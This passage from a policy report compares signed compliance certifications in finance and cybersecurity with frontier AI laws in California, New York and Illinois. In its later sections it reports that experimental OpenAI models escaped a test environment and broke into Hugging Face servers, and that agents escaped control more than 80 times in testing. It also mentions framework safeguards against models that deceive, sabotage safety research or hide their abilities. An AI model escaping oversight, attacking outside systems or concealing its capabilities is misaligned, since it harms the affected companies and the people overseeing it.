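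The trial also produced some evidence in favor of signatures. Weston Smith, the finance chief in August 2002, testified that he had at first refused to sign the new certification and had threatened to resign. He had already taken part in the fraud, but the prospect of certifying it personally alarmed him. His colleagues persuaded him to sign, and he later pleaded guilty to false certification. The requirement to sign made him hesitate, but he did not turn to anyone outside the fraud, and may have had nobody to turn to.

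### Signing before or after filling in a form

For several years, psychologists seemed to have found a simple way to make signatures work better. *Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient* (Shu, Mazar, Gino and colleagues, 2012) reported that people were more honest if they signed a form before filling it in. In one laboratory experiment, participants were paid for each puzzle they reported solving. Of those who signed at the top, 37 percent overstated their score, compared with 79 percent of those who signed at the bottom. The paper also described a field experiment with 13,488 customers of a car insurer. Those who signed first reported driving about 2,400 more miles than those who signed last, which could have raised their premiums. Several government agencies moved the signature line on their forms.

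The original team and two other researchers then repeated the work. In *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020) ran five variations with 4,559 participants and a direct repetition of one of the laboratory experiments with 1,235. They found that signing first had no effect on dishonesty. In 2021 the research blog Data Colada showed that somebody had fabricated the insurance data. The reported mileages were spread evenly from zero to 50,000 and stopped abruptly there, whereas real drivers' mileages cluster around an average. The journal retracted the 2012 paper that September.

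The retraction removes a reason to put the officer's signature at the top of a compliance statement. It has little bearing on whether signing helps at all, because the study mainly compared two places to sign a form. Participants were also reporting their own conduct, minutes afterward, with small sums at stake. An executive signs for the work of hundreds of people over several months, and her main difficulty may be finding out what they did.

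### New York's choice between certifying and confessing

New York's Department of Financial Services, which licenses banks, insurers and mortgage lenders, has had a cybersecurity rule since 2017. More than 3,000 firms had to file the first certificates of compliance in February 2018, according to JD Supra's *The DFS Effect*, which compared the new duty to section 302. Until 2023 a firm could certify only if it had complied with the whole rule, so even a small lapse fixed within days made the certificate wrong.

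BakerHostetler's *Are You Ready for It?* describes section 500.17(b) of the rule as the department amended it in November 2023. By April 15 each year, a company must file one of two documents about the previous calendar year. It can file a *certification of material compliance* despite minor lapses, although several minor lapses may together become material. An *acknowledgment of noncompliance* must identify every section of the rule that the company materially failed to follow, describe how far it fell short, and either give a timetable for fixing the failures or confirm that the company has fixed them.

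The highest-ranking executive and the chief information security officer must both sign, whereas previously one signature was enough. By signing a certification, they confirm that they have reviewed the supporting data and documents, which must be sufficient to "accurately determine and demonstrate" compliance and must include a record of the systems that needed material improvement. The company keeps this material for five years and provides it on request. The department asks companies not to attach it to the filing, so an official who reads only the certificate sees the claim without the evidence, much as under Sarbanes-Oxley.

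The option to file an acknowledgment restores some of the choice that makes a voluntary signature informative. A company that knows of a gap can lawfully report it, and can no longer claim that the form forced it to certify. But the department has not promised leniency to companies that report gaps, so a company that expects no one to check may still prefer to certify.

### Two wrong certificates

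On March 5, 2019, an employee of Residential Mortgage Services, a lender based in Maine, answered a phishing email, a message that imitates a trusted sender to steal a password. The company used multi-factor authentication, which required her to approve an alert for each login in addition to the password, and she approved several logins by the intruder. After the fifth alert she told the company's technical staff, who blocked the intruder but took no further action. Regulation Tomorrow reports that nobody checked whether her mailbox contained customers' private data, although her job was to collect such data from loan applicants.

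A year later the department began a routine examination of the company. During the examination, the company filed its certificate for 2019, signed by its chief information security officer, according to Jones Day's *New York Department of Financial Services Imposes Penalty and Consent Order* (2021). The examiners then discovered the neglected breach and found that the company had never carried out the comprehensive risk assessment that the rule requires. The company investigated the breach properly only after the department prompted it, 18 months after the breach. It agreed to pay $1.5 million in a consent order, a settlement that sets out the regulator's findings. The department concluded that the failure to investigate "undermine[d] the accuracy" of the certificate. Unlike the prosecutors in the Scrushy case, who failed on this point, the department did not need to show that the officer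 had lied.

Healthplex, a dental insurance manager, made a mistake closer to the ones that worry people about AI testing. In 2021 it replaced an email system that had multi-factor authentication and did not check that the new one also required it when staff logged in through a web browser. That November an employee entered her password on a phishing page, and the intruder gained access to more than 100,000 emails. Healthplex reported the breach in April 2022, over four months later, although the rule allowed 72 hours. Data Protection Report's *NYDFS fines licensee $2 million for lack of email retention policy* (2025) lists incorrect certification among the violations, along with the missing multi-factor authentication, the late notice and having no policy for deleting old email.

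The New York Department of Financial Services considered Healthplex's certificates for every year from 2018 to 2021 improper, according to National Law Review's *NYDFS Settles With Healthplex for $2 Million Over Inadequate Cybersecurity Measures* (2025). It imposed a $2 million penalty and ordered an outside audit of the company's login controls. A Healthplex manager might well have remembered correctly that the company had installed multi-factor authentication, but by the end of 2021 the company no longer used the system that had it. An AI developer that tests one version of a model and releases another would be in the same position.

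The department learned of one problem through an examination and the other through a breach, not from the certificates. Phishing attacks likewise revealed that two insurers, First Unum and Paul Revere, had multi-factor authentication that was at first incomplete and later misconfigured, and the insurers agreed to pay $1.8 million in 2021. Linklaters' *NYDFS to covered entities take your annual certifications seriously* argued that the department might have forgiven the slow installation but would not forgive the certificates, and that the companies should have declined to file. But declining to file was risky under the old rule. The National Law Review reported that an insurance agency later agreed to pay $1.9 million for violations that included filing no certificate for two years.

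These orders show that a wrong certificate can be expensive once something else has exposed it, but not how many of the thousands of other certificates were right or whether signing them improved anyone's security. Enforcement continued in 2026, when a group of dental insurers agreed to pay $2.25 million under an order that, according to Pillsbury, bars them from recovering the money through insurance. A much smaller firm, Order Express, paid $250,000 that August. Data Protection Report's *NYDFS levies $250,000 fine on licensee for inadequate cyber risk assessment* (2026) estimated that this was at least 3.3 percent of the firm's revenue. By comparison, California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation under SB 53 is less than 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of any large frontier developer.

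### The federal software form

The federal government tried a lighter version with its software suppliers. After a 2021 executive order on cybersecurity, the White House budget office told agencies to use certain software only if its producer had attested to secure development practices. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, set out the final form in its *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024) and estimated that completing it would take three hours and twenty minutes.

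The chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, had to sign. The signer attested that "to the best of my knowledge" the company consistently used the listed practices. Some practices were specific enough to check, such as keeping separate environments for building software and running a program through which outsiders could report flaws. Others required a "good-faith effort" or records "to the greatest extent feasible". Federal News Network reported that the phrases about good faith and best knowledge were late additions. A software trade group welcomed the changes.

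The form included a warning that a willfully false answer could be a federal crime. It did not require the signer to state what she had read or whom she had questioned, and unlike section 302, it did not require her to certify that she had a system for keeping herself informed. An executive who had made no inquiries could have signed it truthfully, because she would not have known of any lapse.

A producer could also submit a report from an outside assessor, and then nobody at the company had to sign. The assessor needed certification under FedRAMP, the government's security program for cloud services, or written approval from an agency official. An assessor who has examined the company's systems probably knows more about them than its chief executive does, but this option left the company with no named executive who had vouched for the work. Section 404 and SB 1047 both used the outside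 reviewer as a check on the officer, not as a replacement.

A producer that could not attest to every practice could instead name the practices it did not follow, explain how it reduced the resulting risks and submit a plan for improvement. The agency could then keep using the software if it sought an extension or waiver from the budget office. New York had added its acknowledgment of noncompliance four months before CISA published the form.

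The requirement lasted less than two years after that. Russell Vought, the budget office's director, withdrew it on January 23, 2026. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), he called the system "unproven and burdensome" and wrote that it had put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Agencies may still use the form, but each now decides what assurance to demand. The administration had already dropped a plan to write the form into federal procurement rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026).

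Steve Lipner, who heads the software industry group SAFECode, disagreed about the burden. He wrote in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that any company with a mature security program would almost certainly meet the requirements anyway. His group's main complaint had been that the form covered too few of the recommended practices. But if mature companies would have met the requirements anyway, the form could have improved security only at weaker companies, which had the most reason to sign without checking whether they complied. Vought was right that the system was unproven, but his memo offers no evidence that it failed. The government ended it before anyone could compare the software of companies that signed with what they had attested.

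### What frontier AI has and lacks

The accounting and New York certifications had more behind them than the federal form did, and frontier AI currently has only part of it.

| Condition | Company accounts | New York cybersecurity | Federal software form | Frontier AI under US state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled standard | Detailed accounting rules | A list of required controls | Partly; several practices were vague | Each developer writes its own framework |
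| Records behind the claim | Ledgers and evidence of controls | Five years of supporting documents | None specified for the signer | Test records largely left to the developer |
| Outside check | Yearly audit | Examinations by the department | Optional assessor | Yearly audit in Illinois from 2028 |
| Penalty for a wrong claim | Civil and criminal, for the signer | Civil, for the company | Criminal, if willful | Civil, for the company |
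| Common events that expose errors | Bankruptcies and corrected accounts | Data breaches | Data breaches | Few so far |

A settled standard matters most, because without one neither the officer nor the auditor knows what would make the claim false. Accountants have agreed rules for when a sale counts as revenue, although they still argue about difficult cases. AI developers have no comparable rules for how much biological testing is enough, so an auditor would have to judge the claim against the developer's own framework, even if that framework required little.

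Record-keeping is easier to fix. AI developers already run their tests on computers that can log the date, settings and model version, so keeping these logs should cost them far less than Sarbanes-Oxley cost manufacturers with paper invoices in dozens of countries. But SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's duty to keep test records. If New York's financial regulator, which also houses the state's new AI office, asks developers for a certification, it could reuse the wording on supporting documents and the form for admitting noncompliance from its cybersecurity rule.

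The last row of the table is harder to change by legislation. New York learned about many wrong certificates because criminals constantly attack financial companies, and a successful attack shows which control was missing. Frontier AI laws address catastrophes that developers and officials hope will never happen, so a developer could skip its biological tests for years without any visible consequence, and its false certificate would look the same as a true one. A frontier AI regulator would therefore need to examine records before anything went wrong, as New York's examiners did at Residential Mortgage Services.

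## California and New York: published reports and a ban on false statements

Senator Wiener built California's SB 53 on publication. The law gives no official the power to go through a developer's records as New York's examiners did at Residential Mortgage Services. In the opening findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that some developers reported too little. It also cited the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), from the working group Newsom convened in the month of his veto, as evidence that frontier models could pose catastrophic risks. SB 53 made the voluntary practice mandatory and added penalties.

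SB 53 keeps parts of the statement that SB 1047 would have required. The developer must now publish its risk assessments and their results in the transparency report on a public website. But no officer has to sign the report, and nobody has to describe how they checked it or give the state contact details for outside validators. The closest equivalent to the officer's signature is a requirement that the framework cover "internal governance practices to ensure implementation".

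### What a developer must reveal about its tests

SB 53 does not say how detailed a transparency report's summaries of risk assessments, their results and the involvement of third-party evaluators must be. On third parties, a developer might comply by writing "An outside laboratory tested the model for biological risks" or by stating that no outsider took part. It does not have to name the laboratory or describe what access the laboratory had.

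The duty covers only assessments the developer made under its framework. If an engineer runs an unplanned experiment and gets an alarming result, no clause requires the company to include it in the report. The ban on misleading statements limits such omissions, because a report that called the model harmless and left out the result would probably mislead readers.

Developers must send the Office of Emergency Services the confidential summaries of risk from internal use every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that they choose. SB 53 requires the office to review reports of critical safety incidents, but not these summaries. The office may only let staff with a specific need see them, and no clause provides for passing them to the Attorney General, the only official who can seek a penalty if one is false.

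A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing what it is protecting, and keep the original for five years. Nobody has to approve the redactions. The five-year rule applies only to information removed from a published document, so SB 53 does not require a company to keep test logs that it never put in the report.

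### What the Attorney General would have to prove

The central rule in California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* is that a developer "shall not make a materially false or misleading statement". In the earlier example, a company tested its model for biological risks in March and then trained it for three more weeks before release. Suppose the company states in its system card that it "completed the biological testing our framework requires".

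The Attorney General would first have to show that the company is a large frontier developer, which it could hardly deny after publishing a framework under the law. He would then need the published framework and the unpublished log showing which version the team tested. If the card had claimed only that "we tested the model for biological risks", he could argue that this was misleading even if literally true of the March version.

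The Attorney General would also have to show that the error was material, a term that SB 53 does not define. In securities law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A court might similarly ask whether the missing test would have mattered to someone judging the model's safety. The company would reply that the extra training only made the model more polite, and the Attorney General would need an expert to contradict it.

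The company would then invoke the good-faith exception, arguing that the card's author had reasonably relied on a memo from the safety team. SB 53 does not settle which side must prove this. Courts usually expect the party that invokes an exception to show that it applies, which would help the state, but the Attorney General would still want the emails between the author and the engineers.

Suing the company for failing to follow its framework would be simpler, because that violation has no good-faith exception and needs no proof of materiality. The ban on false statements matters more when a company claims to do something that its framework doesn't require. For example, if a chief executive tells a conference that outside experts approve every release, and they don't, the company may have made a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk even though it followed its framework.

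SB 53 bans both large and smaller frontier developers from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but its penalties apply only to large ones and depend on the severity of the violation. A frontier developer with revenue of $400 million could therefore break the ban without owing any penalty under SB 53.

An employee is probably the person most likely to tell the Attorney General about the wrong test. SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against staff responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation. An engineer who trains models may not be in that group, although California's general whistleblower protections still apply to other employees.

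### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent allegation of a violation came about six weeks after SB 53 took effect. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the model was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk under the framework. At that level, the framework requires safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

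OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the point in the safety report published with the model. It also said, based on proxy tests and the judgment of internal experts, that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy, but it has acknowledged that it has no definitive test for that ability.

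The Midas Project disputed both parts of this answer. It argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release, and that the company could not prove the model lacked autonomy, given that an earlier, weaker model had led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, who had worked on SB 1047 for one of its sponsors, read the documents and wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

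If the case went to court, the judge would first have to decide what the framework required. Judges often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, which would hurt OpenAI, but they often read an unclear penal law in favor of the defendant, which would help it. A framework resembles both, because a private company writes it and the state can penalize violations, and SB 53 gives no guidance on which approach fits. Good faith could well defeat a claim that OpenAI's statements about compliance were false, since the company could point to the unclear wording and its experts' advice, but it would be no defense to a claim that OpenAI had broken its framework.

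If OpenAI's clarification in the safety report changed the rule instead of explaining it, the company had also materially modified its framework and had to publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. Under that deadline, a developer could apparently weaken a safeguard, release a model under the weaker rule the same day and publish the change four weeks later.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. Since then, no penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public.

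### How much the frameworks promise

The Midas Project could make its complaint only because OpenAI had tied particular safeguards to a particular level of risk. Many companies promise less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion was whether the company had defined the maximum risk it would accept.

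A framework scored 0 percent on a criterion if it did not mention the subject, 50 percent if it covered the subject moderately well, and 100 percent if it met the highest possible standard. A commitment worded as "we may consider" scored lower than one worded as "we will". Two researchers assigned the initial scores, and two others reviewed them all for consistency. The team then calculated a weighted average for each of four areas and weighted the areas equally in the overall score.

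| Area | Median | Best company | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The last column shows what a company would score if it copied the best provision from any of the twelve on each criterion. The gap between 18 and 54 percent is evidence that most companies could promise far more by copying existing provisions. OpenAI came second overall with 33 percent, and Cohere came last with 8 percent.

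The frameworks are often weakest in the passages an enforcer would most need. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions such as pausing development, and a company that promises only to consider a pause can keep that promise without pausing. Few frameworks described anyone well placed to check whether the company had followed them. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

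xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, showed how a revision can remove a potential breach. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. It released Grok 4 in July 2025, and Stelling and colleagues noted that the model's results on cybersecurity tests exceeded the draft's thresholds. The final framework, published that August, left the thresholds out. SB 53 was not yet in force, but under it a model can only breach a threshold that the framework still contains.

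The scores do not directly measure how checkable each framework is. A short framework with three precise promises would score badly because of everything it left out, even if an auditor could quickly check all three. The study also used a deliberately demanding benchmark and looked only at whether a commitment existed, so a company could earn points for a threshold set far too high. SaferAI, the organization behind the study, had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The researchers disclosed this and published their reasons for every score, so readers can check G42's.

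In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy that the researchers had scored. It had also published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, but the researchers did not score it because they found the older policy more comprehensive. If the compliance framework is the one that California can enforce, then breaking the older policy's fuller promises would not by itself violate SB 53, but a false claim about them still could.

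### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. The incident fell outside the disclosure and enforcement rules of California's SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

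The law's definitions explain how that could happen. A developer must publish a transparency report only when it releases a model, and these models were still in testing. It must report a *critical safety incident* within 15 days, but most categories in the definition require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. An escape from a test environment might not qualify, because a model can break out through a software flaw without deceiving anyone, and the company makes the first judgment about how much the risk has increased.

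In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation. The company had not supported the bill until after Governor Newsom signed it. Calvin welcomed the request because the idea that a model could be dangerous before its release was still new to many policymakers.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. His two claims are that OpenAI created a public nuisance and that it violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models in secure environments under constant oversight, while it was breaking its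 own internal policies and missing signs that agents had already escaped.

These accusations closely resemble the ones SB 53 was written for, but the older Unfair Competition Law suits them better. Under SB 53, Bonta would have to connect OpenAI's assurances either to its published framework or to a catastrophic risk, which has a high threshold of casualties or damage. The Unfair Competition Law has no such threshold. It also lets him seek court orders and the company's profits from the alleged misconduct, whereas SB 53's enforcement section provides only for a fine. He is asking for $2,500 from each defendant per violation, so it would take 400 violations by one defendant to match SB 53's $1 million maximum for a single violation.

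OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the state was singling out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said the company had since strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports. No court has ruled on the state's claims.

The case also shows how hard it is to get evidence without a right to inspect records. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) reported that Bonta intended to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". He served OpenAI with a subpoena in September 2026. In the complaint, the California Attorney General's Office describes the response to its subpoenas as public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages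 to outsiders. OpenAI did tell the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These are one side's descriptions in a lawsuit, but they suggest that even a formal demand may not quickly produce the test log a false-statement case would depend on.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York nearly required more than California. As introduced, the RAISE Act would have made large developers hire outside auditors, but legislators removed that duty before the bill passed, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. When Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she complained in a memorandum that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine reported. She and the legislature then agreed on amendments that brought the act close to California's SB 53, though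 some differences remain.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" each subject | "In detail" how the developer "handles" each subject |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to |
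| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for reporting critical safety incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

The words "in detail" in New York's law could turn out to be the most useful difference between the two states' laws. Both states can penalize a developer for failing to publish a compliant document. But New York's Attorney General could argue that a framework full of "as appropriate" is not compliant, without waiting for the developer to break it, and that argument is harder to make under California's wording.

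New York's summaries may also be shared more widely. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the new office may give them to other agencies and must consider sending them to the Attorney General. But the act defines a critical safety incident the same way SB 53 does, so another attack like the one on Hugging Face might not qualify in New York either. Private citizens cannot sue under the act.

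Every large frontier developer must also renew its disclosure statement, the state's registration form, every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information becomes outdated. A private company must name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company only has to list owners of at least 50 percent, and may have none. The three named contacts answer the state's questions but do not vouch for anything.

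The section on the disclosure statement does not require a signature, an oath or a filer of any particular seniority, though the new office could add such requirements. After a hearing, the office can itself impose the penalty of $1,000 a day for uncorrected false information, but the Attorney General must go to court for the larger penalties. A false address left uncorrected for a year could cost a company $365,000. The office will publish the names of the companies that have filed, and those companies will share the cost of running the office.

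### Disclosure or outside verification

Critics of these laws think a company's own account is not enough. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, summarized SB 53's demands as "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that technology industry lobbying had weakened the law. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told CBS News (*California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*) that the state could not expect the industry to "simply grade its own homework". Her 2026 law on AI auditors regulates who may carry out audits, but Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* noted that it does not require any developer to have one.

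The best argument for requiring only disclosure is that nobody yet knows what an auditor should demand. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed California's auditor laws partly because national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). States that fixed their rules now might lock in poor tests, or tests that differ from state to state. Stelling and colleagues wrote that low scores may be natural in such a young field, which gives this view some support.

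This argument is persuasive about adequacy but much weaker about compliance. An auditor needs access to the log, not an international standard, to find out whether a team ran the test it had promised, or whether it tested the version that the company released.

The Codex dispute partly supports each side. Disclosure let the Midas Project, a small watchdog with no inside access, compare two public documents and allege a breach within days of the release. But the group could not see the evidence behind OpenAI's conclusion that the model lacked long-range autonomy. An auditor with access to the test results could have judged whether the company's experts had good grounds for that conclusion, although a court might still have had to decide what the framework meant.

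## Annual outside audits: the Illinois law and a New York bill

From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require every large frontier developer to let an outside auditor compare its public documents with its internal records. The lead auditor signs to certify the results of the audit, and no company officer has to certify compliance. The signer has therefore examined the evidence but, unlike an officer, has no power to delay a release or fix a fault.

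### What the auditor examines

The audit duty begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. A company whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2028 would qualify on January 1, 2029, and its audit duty would begin that April.

The duty to publish and follow a framework also starts in January 2028, so an auditor hired that month would have almost nothing to examine. The act requires a developer to hire an auditor every year but doesn't set a deadline for the report or say what period it must cover. The first reports may well not appear until 2029. The disclosure statement and the whistleblower protections start earlier, in January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The act's text gives no later date for transparency reports or the ban on false statements.

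The auditor checks compliance with all of section 10 of the act, which covers the framework and whether the company follows it, the transparency reports, the summaries of risk from internal use, the ban on false statements and the rules on redaction. The duty to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours is in section 15, so the audit does not cover it. A developer could miss that deadline and still pass its audit, unless it had promised in its framework to meet the deadline.

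Illinois copied most of section 10 from California, including the developer's freedom to choose its own thresholds. The auditor can report that the developer tested a model and compared the score with its threshold, but the act does not require the auditor to assess whether the threshold was too high.

### Who may audit, and under what restrictions

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by hiring specialists. The act does not explicitly require those specialists to work on the audit itself, although the report must name everyone who did.

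Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make any payment depend on the audit's results. The act does not define "financial interest". Owning shares would clearly count, but it is less clear whether a large consulting contract would. The act does not require developers to change auditors periodically, nor does it bar an auditor's staff from taking jobs at a company they have just audited.

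The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the act. For security, the developer can forbid copying, restrict note-taking, demand confidentiality and require the auditor to read documents on the company's premises.

These precautions make sense for a file that describes how to get past a model's biological safeguards, but they also weaken the audit trail. An auditor who reads a test log in a locked room and leaves without a copy has only memory and perhaps a few notes to rely on if somebody later asks whether the log was for the March or April version of the model.

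### The seven parts of the report

The audit report must contain:

1. a description of whether the developer has "substantially complied" with section 10;
2. any material deviations from section 10, with an explanation and rationale, and any recommendations for improvement;
3. a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has appointed senior staff to carry out its duties and given them real power;
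4. a list of the people involved in the audit;
5. the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts among those people;
6. the audit's methodology and the nature of the information reviewed;
7. the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

Part 6 partly serves the same purpose as the SB 1047 clause requiring an officer to describe how she had verified compliance. An auditor who only interviewed managers would have to disclose that, and a reader could give the conclusion less weight.

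The wording of parts 1 and 2 became weaker during the bill's passage. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, the sponsor, filed the first version of the audit clause on May 11, 2026. It required the report to include "any identified instances of noncompliance" (Illinois General Assembly, *Amendment to Senate Bill 315*, 2026). Her May 19 replacement, published under the same title, introduced "substantially complied" and "material deviations", and both terms are in the final act.

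The act does not define *substantial compliance* or *material deviation*. Lawyers generally use the first to mean achieving a rule's purpose despite falling short in some detail. A deviation is material if it is important enough to affect a reader's judgment. A company can have both, since it may meet its duties on the whole and still have one failure that readers ought to know about.

### A required test, twelve days late

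Suppose a developer releases four models in 2028. Its framework lists 50 steps to complete before each release, including a test of whether the model can help with biological weapons. The company completes every step on time for three models. For the fourth, a server fails, the release goes ahead anyway, and the team finishes the biological test 12 days later. The score is well below the company's threshold.

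The test of the fourth model was meant to inform the decision to release it, but the test ended 12 days afterward and so could not serve that purpose. The company would still appear substantially compliant by a simple count, because it completed 199 of 200 steps on time.

Whether the deviation is material depends on what the company knew on the release date. The delay mattered little if the fourth model was a slightly cheaper version of the third, which had passed the same test a month earlier, but it mattered a great deal if the fourth was the company's most capable model so far. The good score should not settle the question, because nobody had it when the company released the model, and an auditor who relied on it would excuse any risky release that turned out well.

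A careful auditor would probably report that the company substantially complied, list the late test as a material deviation, and recommend that the release software block any model without a complete set of results. Under part 3, the auditor would also ask who had allowed the release. A server failure is bad luck, but a release process that lets a model through without a required test is a fault in the company's controls that could also affect the next model.

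A more lenient auditor could decide the delay was immaterial and omit it from the list. Under the May 11 wording, the auditor would have had to report it.

The auditor's verdict would not protect the company from a penalty. The act penalizes a large frontier developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", and that provision does not include the word "substantially". The Attorney General could sue over the one late test even if the audit report was favorable, though the size of the penalty depends on how severe the violation was. The transparency report might also be a problem. The company had to publish it by the release date, so the company either left out the fourth model's biological results or described results that did not exist yet.

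### Who sees the findings

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The law firm Cooley (2026) described the developer's duty as providing "the audit report" to the state, but the enacted text requires only the redacted copy. Officials can ask for access to the report, but that access is also "subject to the redactions" that the act allows in published documents.

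The May 11 version would have let officials see the report with redactions "only to the extent required by federal law". The version that replaced it eight days later lets the developer withhold from the state whatever it may withhold from the public, on the same grounds as in California. Schweikert (2026) reports in *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* that the amendments that week responded to recommendations and requests from the state's emergency agency, Anthropic, Senate Republicans and Secure AI, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, but she does not say which of them wanted this change.

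The change makes it hard for the state to check the auditor. In the example, the developer might black out the passage about the late test, arguing that it reveals how the company tests for biological risks. The developer would have to describe in general terms what it removed and why. An official who suspected the redaction was unnecessary could accuse the company of failing to publish a compliant document, but would need to read the hidden passage to prove it.

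The next year's auditor could read the redacted text, because the auditor has a right to unredacted copies of published material. The audit covers all of section 10, including the redaction rules. But the developer may hire the same firm again, and a firm that accepted the redaction one year is unlikely to object to it the next.

Officials may still get the full report in other ways, such as by subpoena. Legislators seem to have expected this, because the act exempts from public records requests any unredacted report or auditor's working papers that the state obtains. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years, so it should still exist if a lawsuit begins. The act does not require the auditor to keep working papers or the developer to keep the test logs that the auditor examined.

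An auditor's employee might also want to alert the state. The act protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents, but that appears to exclude an outside firm's staff. The developer may bind the firm to confidentiality, too.

### Penalties and the disclosure statement

A developer that fails to get an independent audit, or to publish and send the report, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and only the Attorney General can sue.

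The act sets no penalty for the auditor. A lead auditor who knowingly certified false results would risk only liability under other laws, such as those on fraud, and the loss of future work. SB 1047 would have let the state fine auditors and demand their full reports.

Starting in 2027, Illinois will also require a large frontier developer to have a current *disclosure statement* on file before it may build, release or run a frontier model in the state. The developer must give the same details of identity, ownership and contacts as on New York's registration form, with the same daily penalty for uncorrected false information, but must renew the statement every year instead of every two. This is not a compliance statement, because it contains no claim about safety, and a developer could file an accurate one while ignoring its entire framework.

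The act lets the emergency agency prescribe the form and decide what information it requires. The agency might try to use this power to add an officer's certification, but a court could well hold that the power covers only details like those on the statutory list.

### New York's S10373

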